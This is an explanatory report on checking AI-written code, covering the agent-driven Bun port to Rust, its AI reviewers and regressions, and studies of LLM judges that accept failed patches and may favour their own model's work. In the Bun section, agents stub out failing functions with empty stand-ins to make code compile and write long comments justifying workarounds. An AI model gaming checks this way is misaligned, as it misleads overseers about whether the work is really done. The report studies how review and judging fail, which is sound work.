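Writing the specification is hard too. *Verina* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 small programming tasks in Lean. The best model wrote specifications that were neither too weak nor too strict for only about half the tasks, and it completed fewer than 5% of the proofs in one attempt. Newer models probably do better at both. Proofs are safer to leave to a model than specifications, because the checker rejects invalid proofs but will accept a valid proof even when the specification misstates the request.

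### Half a million lines in 11 days

Few agent-written projects have had as many automated checks as the port of Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner, who created Bun, supervised the agents alone. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the unreleased model he used, so the company has an interest in the project looking successful.

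Sumner ran about 50 workflows, each a loop in which some agents wrote code and others reviewed it. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once in four worktrees. The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that it would have taken three engineers about a year.

The agents had two references, the Zig code and Bun's test suite. They translated the code file by file, following a written guide to corresponding patterns in the two languages. The test suite is written in TypeScript and tests Bun's external behavior, so it could run unchanged on the new version. On one Linux system, it ran 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 assertions.

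The checks before the merge went as follows:

1. Two AI reviewers examined every change. They saw the patch but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and their instructions were to look for reasons why it was wrong.
2. The Rust compiler checked types and many uses of memory. At one point, it listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves.
3. Agents fixed failing tests until the full suite passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he checked that they were really running.
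4. Sumner compared many files with the Zig originals and tried commands by hand.

He didn't read everything. The final patch added just over a million lines, and at 500 lines an hour, reading it would take about 2,000 hours.

Agents could easily make the code compile without doing the work. When Sumner told them to make it compile, some replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Agents also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

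The reviewers also found faults that the compiler had accepted. In one patch, the program called a library to close a connection, which the library does slightly later. Rust automatically freed the memory before then, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. Sumner doesn't report how many of the reviewers' objections were wrong.

### What failed after the merge

By 8 July, Sumner's team had found and fixed 19 regressions, faults that the port had introduced. He describes four of them. The last column is an inference about what might have caught each one earlier.

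| Fault | Why it got through | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the live-reload feature stopped working | Rust removes a debug assertion from release builds, along with the code inside it | Running the tests on the release build |
| Bun crashed on some text with an odd number of bytes | The Zig version ignored the last byte, but the Rust version required pairs | A differential test with inputs of many lengths |
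| Large projects exceeded a limit on file names | An agent had left a placeholder value in the code | A search for placeholders, or a test with a very large project |
| One command printed "oxfmtr" instead of "oxfmt" | The two languages process color codes at different times | Comparing the printed output of both versions |

A differential test would have suited this project well, since the old program still ran and the new one was meant to behave the same way. Sumner doesn't mention running a general one. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, made a narrow comparison, testing the new version under conditions that had caused memory leaks and connection failures in the old one. The new version handled them, but a comparison limited to the old version's known failures couldn't reveal much about new faults.

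Other problems concerned memory safety, the main reason for choosing Rust. Rust's compiler can't fully check code marked `unsafe`, which programmers use, for example, to call libraries written in C. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and concluded that most could be removed. In July, about 4% of the Rust code was still inside such blocks.

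A mistake in unsafe code can also make ordinary Rust code unsafe. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarizes a public bug report about a function that could leave the program with references to memory that was no longer valid, even if the code calling it had no unsafe blocks. According to *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026), the team began running part of the code under Miri, a tool that looks for such errors as the code runs, three days after the merge. The same change fixed a serious memory fault in one of Bun's data structures.

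Even if Miri had reported no errors, the code could still have contained faults that appear only with inputs or timings the tests never tried. According to Rust's documentation, Miri checks only particular executions.

The team also added fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Like a property-based test, it checks a rule, which may be as simple as "the program must not crash". After 100 billion runs of Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests, which people reviewed.

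In June, Sumner merged *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog* (2026), which dealt with 2,327 notes left in the code after the port. Many were out of date, but some marked real bugs.

Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the port fixed. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. The 128 fixes and 19 regressions don't measure the net change in quality, because the team had years to find bugs in the old version and about eight weeks to find them in the new one.

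### AI reviewers in ordinary projects

Most projects don't give AI reviewers a reference program or a million assertions. The April 2026 study by Chowdhury and colleagues found that projects merged 45.20% of pull requests reviewed only by AI and 68.37% of those reviewed only by people. Part of this gap comes from pull requests that were still open, which made up 20% of the AI-only group and 10% of the human-only group. Excluding these, the merge rates were 56% and 76%.

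None of the AI reviewers in this sample approved a pull request or formally requested changes without a person also taking part, so their comments were only advice to whoever made the decision.

Chowdhury and colleagues also looked for false alarms and trivial comments. They counted a comment as useful if it contained words related to serious problems, such as crashes, security or poor performance. In 60.2% of the 98 rejected pull requests with only AI reviewers, at most 30% of the comments were useful by this measure.

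They conclude that such noise contributes substantially to rejections, but they didn't apply the measure to merged pull requests, where the comments may have been just as noisy. The measure could also count a comment such as "this skips the last member" as noise because it contains none of the chosen words. GitHub's security scanner accounted for 36 of the 98 pull requests, more than any other agent in the sample, so the results don't describe only language models.

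Another study, cited in the same paper, found that developers acted on 60% of human reviewers' comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of AI reviewers' comments. This suggests that a large share of the AI comments weren't worth acting on, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because developers may ignore a correct comment.

### When a better agent makes the judge worse

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, September 2026) measures missed defects more directly. In the study, three models judged patches from 35 versions of a simple coding agent, covering 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each judge saw the bug report and the patch, but couldn't run the code or look at the rest of the repository. The project's tests determined whether a patch was correct.

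| Judge | Failed patches it accepted (median) | Range across agents | Correct patches it rejected (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

If 60 of 100 patches are correct, then at these median rates GPT-5 mini would accept about 52 correct patches and 26 wrong ones, so a third of the patches it accepted would be wrong. GPT-6 Sol would accept about 47 correct patches and 16 wrong ones, so about a quarter would be wrong. Both shares are lower than the original 40%, but a team couldn't safely merge patches based on either model's verdict alone.

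The tests are imperfect, so some of these apparent errors may be correct judgments. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review a sample with access to the maintainers' own fixes. It disagreed with the tests on 23% of the patches that failed them but were accepted by most judges, and on 49% of those that passed but were rejected by most judges. About half of the apparently mistaken rejections may therefore reflect real faults that the tests missed. Adjusting for these disagreements lowered the average rate of false acceptance by only 2 to 4 percentage points, though GPT-5.5 may make some of the same mistakes as the judges.

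On the same tasks, the judges also accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed patches from the weaker half. One likely reason is that a strong agent's wrong patch looks more like a correct one. Li found the same pattern in eight versions of another agent, OpenHands, though on the same 250 tasks. The judges also accepted more of the wrong patches on tasks that few other agents had solved, which is where an independent check would be most useful.

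This makes it hard to use a fixed judge to decide whether a new version of an agent is better. Suppose both versions write correct code half of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct patches from each. It accepts 40% of the old version's wrong patches but 60% of the new version's. The judge's overall acceptance rate then rises from 65% to 75%, although the new version is correct no more often than the old one. In one of Li's comparisons, the tests measured a change of −0.4 points, while two judges measured gains of 8.0 and 9.6.

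A team might try to correct for this with error rates measured on the old version:

estimated success = (acceptance rate − false acceptance rate) ÷ (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

With the old rates, the new version's estimate is (0.75 − 0.40) ÷ (0.90 − 0.40) = 70%. The false improvement has grown from 10 points to 20. Across Li's 60 comparisons, this kind of correction raised the average error from 3.8 points to 19.5. He recommends checking a sample of both versions' current work by a trusted method, such as running tests. With 80 tasks, adding the judges' verdicts to such a check made the estimate only about 5% more precise.

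Li's judges had less information than many commercial reviewers have, so their error rates don't apply directly to those reviewers. But the error rates of a reviewer that runs code could still change with the coding agent, so a team that upgrades its agent should measure its reviewer again.

### Does a model favor its own work?

AI reviewers often check code written by models from the same company. If a model favored its own work, average error rates would understate the risk of having it review its own code.

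Li's evidence is mixed and comes from tasks other than coding. On web-browsing tasks, one Claude judge accepted Claude's failed attempts 5.7 points more often than other agents' failed attempts, while a Llama judge accepted Llama's 7.9 points less often. Only three of his 14 such comparisons showed a clear difference in either direction. In customer-service conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 was lenient toward Claude's failures, and GPT-6 Sol favored GPT-4o. But GPT-5 mini, also from OpenAI, favored Claude.

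Some apparent favoritism arose because the judge, GPT-6 Sol, applied a stricter standard than the official score. It often rejected successful Claude conversations because Claude had used a tool and replied to the customer in the same turn. The written policy forbade this, but the official score did not penalize it, and Claude broke the rule far more often.

Running the reviewer in a separate conversation, as in the Bun port, keeps the reasoning of the agent that wrote the code from influencing the review. The two agents still have the same training, so they may overlook the same kinds of fault.

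### Why layers need different errors

When a change has to pass two checks, the share of faults that get through is:

share the first check misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose each check misses 20% of faults on its own.

| Of the faults the first check misses, the second also misses | Faults that get past both |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 4% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% (the same errors) | 20% |

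In the last case, the second check adds work and catches nothing new. The property-based test, the differential test and the proof of `sort_names` would all miss the mistake with Élodie, because they rely on comparing letter codes. A person who reads French names would probably catch it.

In Li's results, the coding judges tended to make the same kind of error, so a majority vote among them hardly helped. The vote still had a measurable agent-dependent error in 11 of 20 comparisons between versions, compared with 9 to 12 for the individual judges. The customer-service judges, by contrast, erred in opposite directions. On retail tasks, GPT-6 Sol alone was off by nearly 27 points when comparing the two agents and preferred the worse one. When at least three of the four judges had to accept a conversation, the error fell to 0.5 points.

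All 19 known regressions in Bun got past the compiler, two AI reviewers and the test suite. The combined miss rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many faults those checks stopped. Both reviewers were the same model given the same patch, so a different kind of evidence, such as a comparison with the old program, might have added more than the second reviewer did.

Extra checks also produce extra false alarms. If two checks each reject 10% of good changes and their mistakes are independent, together they reject 19%. A team can reject fewer good changes by letting only the more reliable checks block a merge and treating the others as advice.

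### Testing the merged code

All of these checks have to run on the code that people will use. A merge queue does this by building the version of main that would exist after a merge, testing it, and updating main only if the tests pass. The queue would combine Ana's and Ben's changes before anyone else received them, but it would still need a test that uses both to catch a problem between them.

Testing one change at a time can be slow. If the suite takes 30 minutes, the queue can handle at most 48 changes a day. Testing four together raises the limit to 192. But if 5% of changes fail, independently of each other, about one batch in five will fail and have to be split to find the cause.

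The tests also need an environment that other agents can't disturb. Some of Bun's tests use up every network connection on a machine or start about 10,000 processes. Instructions to be careful weren't enough, so Sumner had the operating system limit each test run's memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Operating systems differ too. Bun's Linux tests passed almost a full day before the Windows tests did.

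### Releasing in stages

Some faults appear only in real use. In a staged release, a small group gets the new version first, and the team widens the group if nothing goes wrong. If a fault affects one user in 1,000 at random, a group of 1,000 users has a 63% chance of including someone affected, and a group of 5,000 has a 99% chance. Somebody still has to notice the fault and connect it to the release.

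After the merge on 14 May, Bun offered the Rust version only as a test release. Anthropic's Claude Code began using it on 17 June, and Willison (2026) found the Rust code in his installed copy in July. The first stable version, *Bun 1.4* (2026), followed on 20 August.

Faults still reached users. The release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), dated 4 September, list at least eight regressions from version 1.4.0. One made some web requests with short time limits stop too early, and another broke some addresses reachable only through a company's private network. The second is easy to miss if few early users have such a network. It is unclear from the notes whether the port caused these faults, since version 1.4 also added many features. A day later, *Bun v1.4.2* (2026) fixed two more regressions. Version 1.4.1 had introduced at least one of them, so a hurried repair needs the same checks as any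 other change.

If a new version causes trouble, a rollback restores the old one. This works only if the old program can still read the data correctly. Suppose the club's new version stores fees in cents, so $40 becomes 4000. After a rollback, the old code would read this as $4,000. The new version could instead write the cents to a separate field and keep the old dollar field correct until the club no longer needs to be able to roll back. The club can test the rollback before the release by installing the new version on a copy of its data, adding a member, restoring the old version and checking what that member owes.
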